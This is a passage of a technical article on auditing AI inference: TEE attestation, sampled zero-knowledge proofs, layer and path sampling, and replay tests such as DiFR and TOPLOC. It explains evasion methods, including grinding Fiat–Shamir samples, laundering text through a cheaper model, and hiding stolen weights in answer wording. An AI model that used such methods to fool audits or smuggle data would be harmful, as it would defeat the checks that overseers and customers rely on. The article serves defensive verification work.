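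The Ritual engineer notes that anyone can download the start-up firmware Google publishes for its confidential virtual machines and run it on a private TDX server. The resulting attestation looks like one from Google's data centre, because the standard report contains no signature from Google. Amazon's and Microsoft's attestations do identify the cloud company.

But the scheme shifts trust to the cloud company rather than removing it. Rezabek and colleagues assume that the company is disinterested and would lose more in reputation and future business than it could gain by attacking its own servers. That is plausible when a small lender rents a machine from Google, but it fails when Gemini is audited on Google Cloud, because the company certifying the location is also the one under audit. Proof of location also would not protect the data from a government that can order the cloud company to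 cooperate.

A separate group, the Proof of Cloud Alliance, keeps a shared register of chips and their locations. Its members can inspect a machine in person, and a new entry requires a majority vote. Independent witnesses give an auditor better evidence than the provider's word. But an inspection only shows where the machine was that day, and a TEE.fail attack takes about 15 minutes. The auditor would also need seals, cameras or repeated visits to know that nobody opened the machine afterwards.

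### An organisation vouches for its chips

Sakurai's TEE Anchor is a simpler scheme that doesn't need a TPM. Every current server TEE has a chip identifier that appears in its attestation or in the chip maker's certificates. An organisation reads the identifiers of the machines it controls and signs a certificate for each. The auditor verifies the attestation as usual, then checks that the identifier matches one of these certificates. A key stolen from any other machine fails this check, because the chip maker's certificate connects the key to the chip it came from.

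The extra check took about 5 milliseconds in Sakurai's tests on Intel's SGX and TDX, compared with 300 to 550 milliseconds just to obtain a TPM's signature. If the organisation sells or loses control of a machine, it can revoke the certificate immediately instead of waiting for the chip maker to act. Intel offers a similar mechanism, called Platform Ownership Endorsements, for its own chips, but TEE Anchor also supports AMD's.

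Whether certification helps an audit depends on which organisation does it. A provider that certifies its own servers adds nothing to its claim. A regulator could instead certify machines in a laboratory that neither side controls, or accept a short list of chips at a cloud company with no stake in the result. The provider would then have to send its encrypted weights to a place it does not control, and it may well refuse if the model is valuable.

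Sakurai explicitly leaves out attackers who can reach the organisation's own machines and those who tampered with the hardware before delivery. The Milan result makes both gaps more serious. Locked doors do not stop an administrator who can replace the firmware remotely. A previous owner could also have extracted the root seed before selling the chip, and the organisation would then be certifying a chip whose key someone else has. An organisation that certifies chips for audits should buy them new and exclude Milan chips.

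### Running the audit on several makers' chips

Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on several makers' hardware. If the auditor accepts a result only when all the machines agree, a forger has to break every machine, but someone trying to steal the confidential material still has to break only one.

Suppose each of three platforms has a 10% chance of being broken, independently of the others. The chance that all three fail, which would allow a false result, is $0.1^3$, or 0.1%. The chance that at least one fails and leaks the secrets is $1-0.9^3$, or about 27%. Both figures would be 10% with a single platform, so using three reduces the risk of a false result by a factor of 100 but nearly triples the risk of a leak.

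The improvement in integrity is probably smaller in practice, because the failures are not independent. Chuang and colleagues attacked Intel and AMD hardware with the same type of equipment, and used the forged Intel reports to pass Nvidia's attestation as well. If the provider houses all three machines, it can attack them one after another for a few thousand dollars. The machines therefore need different owners as well as different makers, which means sending the weights to more companies. Uncompromised machines may also produce slightly different results because their arithmetic differs, so the auditor has to set a tolerance in advance to avoid rejecting valid results.

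Multiparty computation could reduce the risk of a leak by splitting the secrets so that no machine holds all of them. The Ritual engineer points out that this makes the computation slower and requires much more network traffic, which would be a heavy burden for a large language model. Repeating the audit in several TEEs is therefore most attractive when a leak would do little harm, for instance when the model's weights are already public and the auditor will discard the test cases after one use. For a secret model, a single well-guarded machine with a neutral owner is probably better, perhaps with ZK proofs of a few randomly chosen computations as an extra check.

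## Proving only a random sample of the computation

Even with FlashProve, proving an answer takes 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as producing it. A provider that proved one answer in 10,000 would add less than 1% to its GPU time. The auditor could not be certain about the other 9,999 answers, but it could calculate its chance of catching a provider that cheats regularly.

### How many audits it takes

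Let c, the deviation rate, be the share of requests on which the provider cheats. Let d, the detection probability, be the chance that auditing a cheated request exposes it. A randomly chosen audit catches the provider only if it lands on a cheated request and also exposes the cheating, which has probability cd. The provider gets through one audit with probability 1 − cd, and through N independent audits with probability $(1-cd)^N$. The auditor's chance of catching it at least once is therefore

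$$P=1-(1-cd)^N$$

Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, work through a case with a weak test. The provider cheats on 10% of requests, and an audit exposes only 1% of those, so cd = 0.001. For a 95% chance of catching it, the auditor needs

$$N=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999}\approx 3{,}000$$

The auditor needs the same 3,000 audits whether the provider answers a million requests a day or a billion, because the formula doesn't depend on the size of the service. For 95% confidence, the number of audits needed is approximately 3/(cd).

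| Share of requests cheated (c) | Audits needed if d = 1 | Audits needed if d = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 2,995 |
| 1% | 299 | 29,956 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 299,572 |

With an exact ZK proof, d is practically 1. A check that has to tolerate small numerical differences can have a much lower d.

Sampling saves the most for large services because the number of audits is fixed. 3,000 audits cover three in a million of the billion requests a chatbot company handles in a day, but almost a third of the 10,000 decisions a lender makes in a month.

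### A single bad answer

Suppose the lender gives exact proofs for 300 of its 10,000 monthly decisions, chosen at random. If it used an unapproved model for 100 applicants, the regulator has about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. If it used that model for a single applicant, the chance is only 3%. Auditing again next month doesn't help that applicant, whose decision was in only one draw. In general, the chance of catching a particular bad answer is rd, where r is the share of requests audited (the sampling rate) and d is the chance that the test detects a bad answer it checks. With the weak test above and 3,000 audits out of a billion requests, rd is 3 in 100 million.

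The same limit applies to any large object that an auditor checks in parts. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) considers an auditor who recomputes k of a model's N blocks of weights to check that the provider quantized the model honestly. If someone has tampered with m blocks, the auditor's chance of finding one is at most km/N. To be 95% sure of finding a change to a single block, the auditor therefore has to recompute 95% of the blocks, and a 7-billion-parameter model has about 27 million of them in this scheme.

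The formula also assumes that the provider cheats as often on audited requests as on others. In the *IMMACULATE* design, the auditor poses as an ordinary customer and sends its own requests. If the provider cheats only one company, and none of the auditor's requests appear to come from that company, c is zero for every audit. To detect such targeting, an auditor has to sample real customers' requests.

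A low chance of detection can still deter a provider if the penalty is high enough. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, give a condition for a provider that cares only about its expected profit. In the notation used here, with g for the gain from cheating once and F for the fine, it is

$$r\,d\,F>g$$

For the lender, rd is 0.03, so the fine must be more than 33 times the gain. A regulator can plausibly impose such a fine when the gain is a few cents of computing time, but this is much harder when someone has a large stake in a single decision.

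### Why the provider has to commit first

If the lender knew in advance which 300 decisions the regulator would check, it could use the approved model for those and any model it liked for the rest. The regulator therefore has to draw the sample after the lender has committed to its records. For claims about a model's properties, *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) uses fresh test data only after the provider has committed to its model, as zkLLMPoT does.

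A hash chain is a simple way to fix a long series of records. The provider hashes each record together with the hash before it:

$$h_i=H(h_{i-1}\,\|\,\text{record}_i)$$

Scaramuzza and colleagues tested a sampling scheme in which a fraction of the requests get a full ZK proof and a hash chain covers the others. At the end of the month, the lender publishes the last hash in the chain. If the lender later changes, removes or reorders a record, the published hash no longer matches the records.

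The chain does not show that the unsampled records are correct. *ReplayAudit* (2026), which applies the idea to fine-tuning, notes that the hashes fix the order and content of its records of training steps, but only repeating a step can show whether the provider carried it out properly. A chain also can't reveal a record that the provider left out from the start. To detect such an omission, customers need receipts they can compare with the chain. *IMMACULATE* has no chain and instead gives each customer a separate hash with the answer.

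### Retrying until the sample is harmless

The Fiat–Shamir transform can select the sample by hashing the provider's own commitments, so the auditor doesn't have to send anything during the audit. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) recommends this for a system that proves a language model layer by layer and lets an auditor check only some of the layers. Wang warns that the provider must not know the selection before committing.

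The transform is safe for a full proof because a false claim might pass only once in $2^{100}$ attempts, which is more than anyone can make. A random sample misses cheating far more often. In an attack called grinding, the provider can prepare a false record, compute which parts the hash selects, and start again with a slightly different commitment if the selection would expose the cheating.

Lim and Yong measured how long this attack takes. They divided a run of GPT-2 into chunks, 25 of which could be sampled, and falsified one intermediate result, which made two chunks wrong. A random sample of ten chunks should catch this 65% of the time. Their simulated attacker recomputed the commitment until the sample missed both bad chunks. This took three attempts on average and at most 16 in 200 trials, at about 12.5 milliseconds per attempt on a laptop. At that speed, an attacker could evade a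 sample with a 99.9% chance of detection in 12.5 seconds on average.

The remedy is randomness from outside, such as a number the auditor sends after receiving the commitment, or the output of a public randomness service at a time agreed in advance. Lim and Yong add that the auditor may accept only one commitment per request. A provider that could register a hundred commitments before the draw and pick one afterwards, or choose which past output of the randomness service to use, could still grind. Retries after a supposed technical fault must also not lead to a new draw.

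A provider can also refuse to supply a proof once it sees an unfavourable sample. No protocol can prevent this, so the auditor should announce in advance that it will count a missing proof as a failed audit. Otherwise the provider could avoid proving any dangerous request by claiming to have lost a file.

### IMMACULATE: sampling whole requests

*IMMACULATE* is meant to catch providers that cut costs by serving a smaller model, rounding the weights more than they admit, or billing for tokens they never generated. Guo and colleagues assume that such a provider cheats on at least 10% of requests, since less would hardly be worth its while, and that it can't distinguish the auditor from other customers. An audit has four steps:

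1. The provider publishes a hash of the full-precision model it claims to use.
2. For every answer, it records the logits, the scores from which the model chooses each token, and sends the customer a hash of them with the answer.
3. The auditor sends an ordinary-looking request. As soon as it has the answer and the hash, it identifies itself and demands a proof.
4. The provider runs the request again on the full-precision model and proves how far the new logits are from the recorded ones.

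The second run would rarely reproduce the first exactly, because GPU arithmetic varies slightly between runs. A tiny difference can change one token, which can then change the rest of the answer. Guo and colleagues avoid this by forcing the second run to use the tokens of the first. Both runs then process the same text, so the provider can compare them token by token.

One measure is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If the served model gives "yes" a probability of 0.60 and "no" 0.40, while the reference gives 0.57 and 0.43, the distance is 0.03. The proof outputs the distribution of these distances over the whole answer. It also establishes that the recorded logits lead to the tokens the customer received and that the bill states the correct number of tokens. The last check matters because some providers charge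 for reasoning that the customer never sees.

*IMMACULATE* doesn't require the two runs to agree exactly, so an honest provider can keep serving its usual floating-point model and still prove its answers.

Guo and colleagues tested four models on 1,500 questions from three datasets. They ran the original models with 16-bit numbers. To simulate cheating, they used 8-bit numbers or, for two of the models, substituted a smaller model from the same family, replacing Llama 3 70B with Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-32B with Qwen3-14B.

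| Claimed model | Tokens with distance above 0.1: honest | 8-bit | Smaller model | Cheated requests detected: 8-bit | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.017% | 1.7% | 11% | 5.3–9.7% | 42–99% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.17% | 4.8% | 28% | 1.3–3.6% | 96–97% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.074% | 5.5% | not tested | 2.0–5.0% | not tested |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0.0066% | 1.6% | not tested | 3.0–10.3% | not tested |

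The test flags a request if too many of its tokens exceed a set distance. It misses most 8-bit answers because Guo and colleagues chose strict thresholds to protect honest providers. They required the test to detect only about 5% of the 8-bit answers in a set-up dataset and then minimised false positives. Every detection rate in the table is above the 1% used in their worked example, so a few thousand audits should be enough. They did not test overbilling, but argue mathematically that it amounts to serving a different model with extra dummy steps.

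The example assumes that a single flagged request proves cheating. Guo and colleagues instead propose running 3,000 audits a day and tolerating up to three flags. With cd = 0.001, a cheating provider exceeds that limit on about 35% of days, so the chance of catching it reaches 95% after a week. If the test wrongly flags no more than one honest request in 100,000, an honest provider would exceed the limit on fewer than one day in ten million.

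That false-positive rate is the weakest part of the evidence. The test flagged none of the honest requests, but there were only a few thousand, so Guo and colleagues estimated the rate by fitting a statistical model of rare events to the observed distances and extrapolating. A few thousand clean results can't by themselves rule out a rate close to one in 1,000. At that rate, an honest provider would get as many flags as the cheat in the example. Before an auditor accuses anyone on this basis, it should run the test on several hundred thousand answers that it knows to be honest.

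A provider might try to commit to invented logits. Guo and colleagues argue that this wouldn't help a provider trying to save money, because any cheap way to produce logits closer to the full model's would itself be a better cheap model, which the provider could serve instead. The argument doesn't cover a provider that runs the full model and then changes one important word, say from "approve" to "reject". In a long answer, one large distance might not raise the share of suspicious tokens above the threshold. An auditor concerned about this should also check the largest distance in each answer. Large distances were rare in the honest runs, where at most six tokens in 100,000 had a distance above 0.3.

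The design slows everyday service only slightly, since recording and hashing the logits reduced throughput by 0.3 to 1.0%. The provider has to store about a kilobyte per token for the largest open models, and can delete the data if no audit request arrives within a set time. Proving one answer took 400 to 900 times as long as generating it on GPUs. At the upper end, 3,000 proofs take as long as generating 2.7 million answers. That is less than 0.3% of a day's work for a service with a billion daily requests, but almost three times the day's work for a service with a million.

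These proving times are for running the last step on an ordinary processor inside an Intel TDX enclave, not for generating a ZK proof. Guo and colleagues present *IMMACULATE* as a way to audit without trusted hardware, and the design permits a ZK proof in that step. But an auditor of the tested prototype has to trust Intel's attestation, and a provider with a key stolen by an attack such as TEE.fail could sign a harmless set of distances without running the reference model. A ZK version would remove this weakness, but how much computation it would need is unknown.

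### Sampled Layerwise Proofs: sampling parts of one answer

A provider can also prove part of the work behind each answer instead of all the work behind a few answers. Lim and Yong do this in Sampled Layerwise Proofs, a protocol built on DeepProve's code. They divide the model's computation into chunks, roughly two per layer. The provider runs the model and commits to the values that pass from each chunk to the next. Neighbouring chunks share one commitment, so the provider can't claim one output for a chunk and feed a different input to the next.

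Only then does the random draw take place. The provider proves the selected chunks and always adds the first and the last, which tie the computation to the customer's prompt and to the answer. If there are M other chunks, b of them are wrong and the auditor draws s, the chance of finding at least one bad chunk is

$$p=1-\binom{M-b}{s}\Big/\binom{M}{s}$$

Lim and Yong proved five of Llama-2-70B's 163 chunks, three of them drawn at random from a pool of 161. The chance of catching a single bad chunk in that pool was therefore 3/161, or 1.9%. If the same fault were present in every audited answer, the auditor would need 37 independent audits for a 50% chance of finding it and 160 for a 95% chance. If every answer were audited, the deterrence condition would require a fine of about 54 times the gain from cheating.

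The 1.9% figure applies to an attacker who alters the computation at one point and does everything else correctly. Such an attacker can change the answer but saves almost no computing time. A provider that wants to save time has to skip work, and the equations for each skipped chunk will probably fail. If half the chunks are wrong, checking a random sample of three catches the provider about 87% of the time. Chunk sampling is therefore much better at detecting a substitute that takes less computing than at detecting a single targeted manipulation. Hollow weights, the attack described by Gong and colleagues, are an exception because they satisfy all the equations with much less work.

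A test on TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters and 47 chunks, shows most clearly how much the provider saves by proving fewer chunks. Each row gives the result of one run on the same computation.

| Chunks proved | Chance of catching one bad chunk | Time to commit and prove | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (first and last only) | 0% | 63 s | 0.08 MB |
| 4 | 4% | 159 s | 1.3 MB |
| 7 | 11% | 277 s | 1.9 MB |
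| 12 | 22% | 325 s | 5.3 MB |
| All 47 | 100% | 1,256 s | 27.2 MB |

Proving seven chunks of an answer takes 22% as long as proving all of it. In the same total time, the provider could instead prove 22% of its answers in full, which would give a 22% chance of catching any given cheated answer. If only one chunk of that answer is wrong, full proofs are twice as likely to catch it as sampling seven chunks of every answer. If three chunks are wrong, chunk sampling is better, with a 30% chance, and if nearly all are wrong, it catches almost every cheated answer. An auditor should therefore prefer chunk sampling against cost-cutting and full proofs of selected answers against subtle tampering.

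For the 70-billion-parameter model, committing to all 163 chunks and proving five took 1,259 seconds. The proof was about 4.5 megabytes, and a verifier without access to the weights could check it in 46 seconds. But the model first had to run in the whole-number arithmetic the proof requires, which took 13.5 hours on a server without a GPU for a text of at most eight tokens. Preparing the weights took another 5.4 hours, though the provider only has to do that once. A sampled proof is therefore possible at this size but not yet practical.

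Proving time depends mainly on the size of the model rather than the length of the text, so Lim and Yong also packed several requests into one computation. For TinyLlama, proving twelve short requests together took 182 seconds, compared with an estimated 1,188 seconds separately. However, all twelve requests share one random draw. If that draw misses a bad chunk, the chunk goes unchecked for every request, so the auditor must count the batch as one audit in the formula for P.

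The prototype isn't suitable for confidential models. Its proofs lack the random masking that would hide the weights, so an auditor might learn something about them, and Lim and Yong therefore don't claim the proofs are zero-knowledge. They also generated the public parameters themselves for testing, and whoever generates those parameters could forge proofs. The proofs apply to a version of the model that uses whole numbers. For TinyLlama, this version chose the same next token as the original at about 85% of positions. Both authors work for TrueOpen, which plans to use the protocol in a commercial network, but they report these limits openly.

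Other designs combine layer sampling with secrecy. *PrivaDE* (2025), a protocol for markets in which people sell data to model owners, picks inputs and layers at random and has the model owner prove each selected step in zero knowledge. In its example, the owner proves 150 of 1,000 steps, so a single wrong step has a 15% chance of being checked. Wang's *NanoZK* also hides the weights. Wang suggests checking first the layers where errors affect the output most. This makes good use of a limited number of proofs, but a provider that can predict which layers will be checked can tamper with the others.

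### Opening a few paths through the network

A provider can avoid proof systems entirely by revealing small parts of the computation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), the provider builds a Merkle tree over the trace, the complete list of values the network's neurons took while producing an answer. The provider has already published a similar commitment to the weights.

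The auditor then picks a random neuron in the output layer. The provider reveals that neuron's value, the values of all the neurons that feed into it and the weights of those connections. The auditor recomputes the neuron's value and compares it with the revealed one. Then it picks one of the feeding neurons at random and repeats the check, layer by layer, until it reaches the input.

For Llama-2-7B, committing to the trace took 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM needed 388 seconds to prove an inference on the same machine. The auditor's check took 12 milliseconds, compared with 2.4 seconds for zkLLM. The proof was larger, at about 3.4 megabytes compared with zkLLM's 183 kilobytes.

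This speed depends on an extra assumption, called trace separation, that when two models give clearly different outputs, their internal values also differ in so many places that a random path will almost certainly hit a difference. Anchuri and colleagues tested this with two image classifiers, one trained to tell dogs from cats and the other to tell dogs from squirrels. On pictures of dogs, the two classifiers differed measurably along all 176,100 random paths. Llama-2-7B and its chat version also differed on every path, although their weights are very similar. The differences were small in the early layers and grew towards the output, which is why checking isolated neurons at random would not work as well.

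These experiments support the assumption when a provider runs a different model and commits to that model's real trace. A provider could also forge a trace. Anchuri and colleagues tried several ways of forging one, including an optimisation method that searched for values consistent with the claimed weights, and none succeeded over millions of paths. But failed attacks are weaker evidence than a proof, because someone may find a better attack.

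A provider that falsifies a single neuron and computes everything after it correctly will usually evade detection. In a layer of 4,096 neurons, one random path has a 1 in 4,096 chance of passing through that neuron, so the auditor would need about 12,000 independent paths to find it with 95% confidence. Like chunk sampling, this method is much better at detecting a substituted model than a precise manipulation.

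The scheme also reveals secrets, because the auditor sees the selected weights and neuron values unencrypted. About half of each proof consists of weights and the hashes that authenticate them, so 3,000 audits could reveal several gigabytes of a model of about 14 gigabytes. Anchuri and colleagues suggest proving the checks along a path in zero knowledge, which should still take much less computation than proving the whole network, but they have not built this. They also have not resolved how to remove the live exchange with the auditor, because the Fiat–Shamir transform is risky when a false trace has a substantial chance of passing. For now, the scheme is best suited to models with public weights, where the auditor can send its challenges directly.

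## Re-running sampled outputs against a reference model

In reference replay, an auditor runs its own copy of the model on the same input the provider received and compares the two answers, so the provider doesn't need to prove anything. The provider keeps its usual hardware and software, and the auditor replays only a random sample of answers. But the auditor can't require the two answers to be identical, because even an honest provider's answers vary from run to run.

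### Why honest runs differ

Computers store fractions to a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, the result rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4 and then adds 1,000, the total is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

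Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that outputs vary between runs mainly because batch size varies. A server processes requests from several customers together in a batch, and its kernels split long sums differently depending on the size of the batch. That size depends on how busy the server is, which the auditor can't see. Many engineers attribute the variation to GPU cores finishing in an unpredictable order, but a GPU that repeats the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times gives exactly the same result each time.

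The company asked Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times. The model always took the highest-rated token, so there was no deliberate randomness, but it still produced 80 different answers. The most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

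Batch-invariant kernels add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these, all 1,000 answers were identical. But they slow the server down. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), SGLang now has a deterministic mode that builds on this work. *CoRun* (2026) gets the same effect by padding. In its test of three models, 32 prompts gave identical tokens and probabilities whether each ran alone or in a batch of 32, though the answers were at most eight tokens long.

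If the provider and the auditor use the same deterministic kernels, software and type of GPU, the auditor can require their outputs to match exactly. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) explains that settings which make one GPU architecture deterministic do not make two different architectures, such as Nvidia's V100 and H100, produce the same results. In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) worked out how the matrix units of three Nvidia architectures round and order their additions, and reproduced the units' results exactly on a CPU. An auditor could therefore check a matrix multiplication without owning the provider's GPU, but would still have to match the model's other operations.

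Exact matching also requires every provider to adopt deterministic software, and not all will accept the loss of speed. When Lim and Yong repeated GPU runs of a fixed model on the same input, four of 20 repeats differed from the first run. For most services, the auditor needs a test that tolerates small differences.

### Scoring each token with a shared seed

In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) developed such a test, called Token-DiFR (for "divergence from reference"). It relies on the random numbers that serving software uses to choose a token from the logits. A starting number, called the seed, determines the whole sequence of random numbers, so an auditor who knows the seed can reproduce them.

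Many serving programs, including vLLM, add a random number from the Gumbel distribution to each logit and pick the token with the highest total. This selects each token with exactly the probability the model assigned to it. If $\ell_i$ is the logit of token $i$, $g_i$ its random number and $T$ the temperature, a setting that controls how varied the text is, the total is

$$z_i=\ell_i+T g_i$$

As in *IMMACULATE*, the replay uses the tokens the provider actually returned. The auditor feeds the prompt and the complete answer through its copy of the model in one pass, which gives the logits at every position. This is cheaper than writing the answer again, because a GPU typically processes existing text three to five times as fast as it generates new text. At each position, the auditor finds the token $\hat t$ that it would have picked and compares it with the provider's token $t^*$:

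$$\delta=z_{\hat t}-z_{t^*}$$

Suppose a lender's model has a vocabulary of three tokens and runs at temperature 1.

| Token | Logit | Random number from the seed | Total | Score δ if the provider returned this token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| approve | 2.0 | −0.3 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| reject | 1.5 | 0.9 | 2.4 | 0 |
| refer | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.8 |

The auditor expects "reject", because the random numbers outweigh the higher logit of "approve". If the lender secretly runs a quantized model whose logits are 2.3, 1.0 and 0.4, its totals are 2.0, 1.9 and 0.8, so it returns "approve" and the auditor records a score of 0.7. An honest lender's logits might differ from the auditor's by 0.01, which can change the token only when two totals are almost equal, and the score is then close to zero.

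A quantized model usually picks the expected token. A 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B returned the expected token 92% of the time, compared with 99% for honest runs. The auditor therefore caps extreme scores, averages over many tokens and compares the average with a threshold it set in advance from runs it knows to be honest.

### How many tokens the test needs

Karvonen and colleagues tested three models on 2,000 prompts. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a batch of tokens from a deviating set-up scores higher than an honest batch. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. An auditor also needs to know how well the test works when false accusations are rare, so they calculated a second AUC using only thresholds with a false-positive rate below 1%. The table shows the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models. The KV cache holds intermediate results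 for earlier tokens, and storing it in 8 bits saves memory.

| Tokens in the batch | 4-bit weights: AUC | With false positives under 1% | 8-bit KV cache: AUC | With false positives under 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.978 | 0.792 | 0.832 | 0.537 |
| 300 | 0.9993 | 0.977 | 0.922 | 0.587 |
| 1,000 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.979 | 0.718 |
| 10,000 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |

The paper's headline claim, an AUC above 0.999 for 4-bit quantization within 300 tokens, comes from the first AUC column. A safer minimum is 1,000 tokens for an auditor who may have to defend an accusation, and detecting a subtle change such as the 8-bit cache takes about 10,000. Each batch mixes tokens from many answers, so these figures describe the test's power against a provider that deviates on every request. If the provider cheats on only a tenth of its requests, pooling all of them weakens the signal,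 so the auditor should score long answers separately and use the detection formula from the previous section to decide how many to sample.

### Mismatched GPUs and software

Using different GPUs for the provider and auditor made almost no difference for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, but a large difference for Qwen3-30B-A3B. When the auditor used an H200, honest answers from another H200 matched at practically every token, while honest answers from an A100 matched at only 97% of tokens. The honest A100 answers had an average score of 0.02, the same as answers from an H200 with an 8-bit KV cache. Qwen3-30B-A3B is probably more sensitive because it is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a tiny numerical difference can send a token to a different part of the network.

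An auditor who has to accept either type of GPU must set a higher threshold, and so misses small deviations. Averaging scores over 10,000 tokens did not reveal that a provider had raised the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1, but a few thousand tokens were enough when the auditor matched the provider's GPU type, number of GPUs and software.

Different software can matter even more. Honest runs with Hugging Face's software had an average score of 0.06, compared with 0.05 for the 4-bit model (ignoring tokens excluded by the auditor's sampling rules). Karvonen and colleagues left the Hugging Face runs out of the honest baseline. That is defensible if the provider has promised to use vLLM, but otherwise the auditor could wrongly accuse a provider that merely uses another common program. The auditor and provider should therefore agree on acceptable hardware and software before the audit.

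Like the test in *IMMACULATE*, this one can miss a single changed word in a long answer. The auditor could look for individual tokens with very high scores, but honest runs produce those too. Serving software often limits the choice to, say, the 50 highest-rated tokens, and a rounding difference can push the provider's token just outside the auditor's list, which gives it the maximum score. This happened to about four in 10,000 honest tokens from Llama 3.1 8B, so one such token justifies a closer look but doesn't prove tampering.

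### A trial on public services

In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues tested five companies that served Llama 3.1 8B to the public, collecting about 500,000 tokens from each. They set the temperature to zero so that the software would always pick the token with the highest logit, which removes the need for a shared seed. Groq's score was between those of the 16-bit model and the version with an 8-bit cache, which fits the near-16-bit service it advertised. Silicon Flow advertised an 8-bit model and scored like one. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra scored higher.

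Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older format for chat messages, with a different system prompt. Karvonen and colleagues think this explains much of the two providers' divergence. A high score therefore shows that the provider's set-up differs from the auditor's, but the auditor still has to find out how it differs and whether the difference matters.

A dishonest provider could pass this kind of test by using the right model only for requests at temperature zero. To audit ordinary requests, the auditor needs the provider's sampling code and a way to set the seed. The provider should not choose the seed afterwards, because it could try many seeds until the claimed model produced the token the provider wanted. Karvonen and colleagues have not tested speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them.

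### Fingerprints of the model's internal state

A provider can supply more evidence by recording some of the model's activations, the numbers its layers produce for each token. TOPLOC, an earlier method from 2025, records the positions and values of the 128 largest activations in the final layer. The auditor runs the text through the reference model and checks whether the activations are similar to the recorded ones. According to Karvonen and colleagues, TOPLOC's original test used a single threshold for all models and failed to detect quantization.

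Their own version, Activation-DiFR, compresses the whole vector of activations. The provider and auditor use a shared seed to generate the same random matrix $P$, which has far fewer rows than the vector has entries. The provider sends $f=Pa$, where $a$ is its activation vector, and the auditor computes $\hat f=P\hat a$ from its own vector $\hat a$. The score is the distance $\lVert f-\hat f\rVert$. Random projections roughly preserve distances, so two very different vectors of 4,096 entries remain far apart after each is compressed to, for example, eight entries.

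Activations differ even when the chosen tokens agree, so every token provides evidence. Activation-DiFR perfectly separated the 4-bit version of Qwen3-30B-A3B from honest runs with four tokens, and detected the 8-bit cache almost perfectly with 16. It matches TOPLOC's accuracy while requiring the provider to send 25 to 75% less data. Detecting the 8-bit cache on mismatched GPUs with an AUC of 0.999 required 7.25 bytes per token instead of 32.

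However, a matching fingerprint shows only that the claimed model could have processed the text, not that it wrote it. Suppose a lender uses a cheaper model to write a rejection letter, then runs the finished letter through the approved model and records genuine activations. When the auditor runs the letter through the approved model, the activations match perfectly. In the tests, Activation-DiFR did no better than chance at detecting a wrong seed at the strict false-positive rate, because the seed affects which token the software picks but not how the model processes it.

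A provider could save money by cheating this way, with a small model writing the text and the large one only reading it. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, calls this laundering. Karvonen and colleagues argue that it saves nothing because the provider still has to run the correct model, but this overstates the protection, since they also estimate that processing a finished text is three to five times as fast as generating it. Token-DiFR detects this kind of cheating because it also checks each choice of word against the seed. Karvonen and colleagues recommend using both tests when an audit needs the highest confidence.

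### Searching for hidden data in answers

A provider can also use replay to protect its own model. An attacker who has taken over its servers could steal the weights by encoding them in the wording of ordinary answers for an accomplice to decode. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a separate, well-protected server that replays a random sample of answers with the recorded seeds and flags unlikely tokens.

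Re-running sampled outputs against a reference model limits how much an attacker can hide in them. If the check would accept only one token at a position, the attacker has no choice there and can't send anything. If it would accept two, the attacker can send one bit, and in general $n$ acceptable tokens allow $\log_2 n$ bits. In the experiments, rounding differences left more than one plausible token at only about 2% of positions.

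Rinberg and colleagues tested four models with 3 to 30 billion parameters on 500 prompts. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check limited hidden data to less than 0.5% of what an attacker could otherwise send, which slows a theft by a factor of more than 200. Stealing a one-terabyte model might take over 200 days instead of one. They add that an attacker might find prompts with more ambiguous positions than the ones they tested.

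The paper gives the false-positive rate as below $10^{-2}$, or 1%, in its abstract, but as $10^{-2}$%, or one in 10,000, in its introduction. An honest 500-token answer would get about five false flags at the higher rate, while at the lower rate there would be about one false flag in every 20 such answers. A security team would need to measure the false-positive rate on its own traffic before blocking answers automatically.

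### Replay when the weights are public

In Rinberg and colleagues' design, the provider checks its own servers, so the weights never leave the provider. Both versions of DiFR require a copy of the model, which an outside auditor does not have if the model is secret. Song points out that the checker also needs the seed and the full input. Customers of a commercial chatbot usually don't have the seed or the full input, which includes hidden instructions.

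If the weights are public, the auditor can download them and send its own prompts, as in the trial with Llama 3.1 8B. This method suits a company that rents computing power from an outside host and wants to know whether it is getting the model it pays for, but it does not work for a lender's private scoring model.

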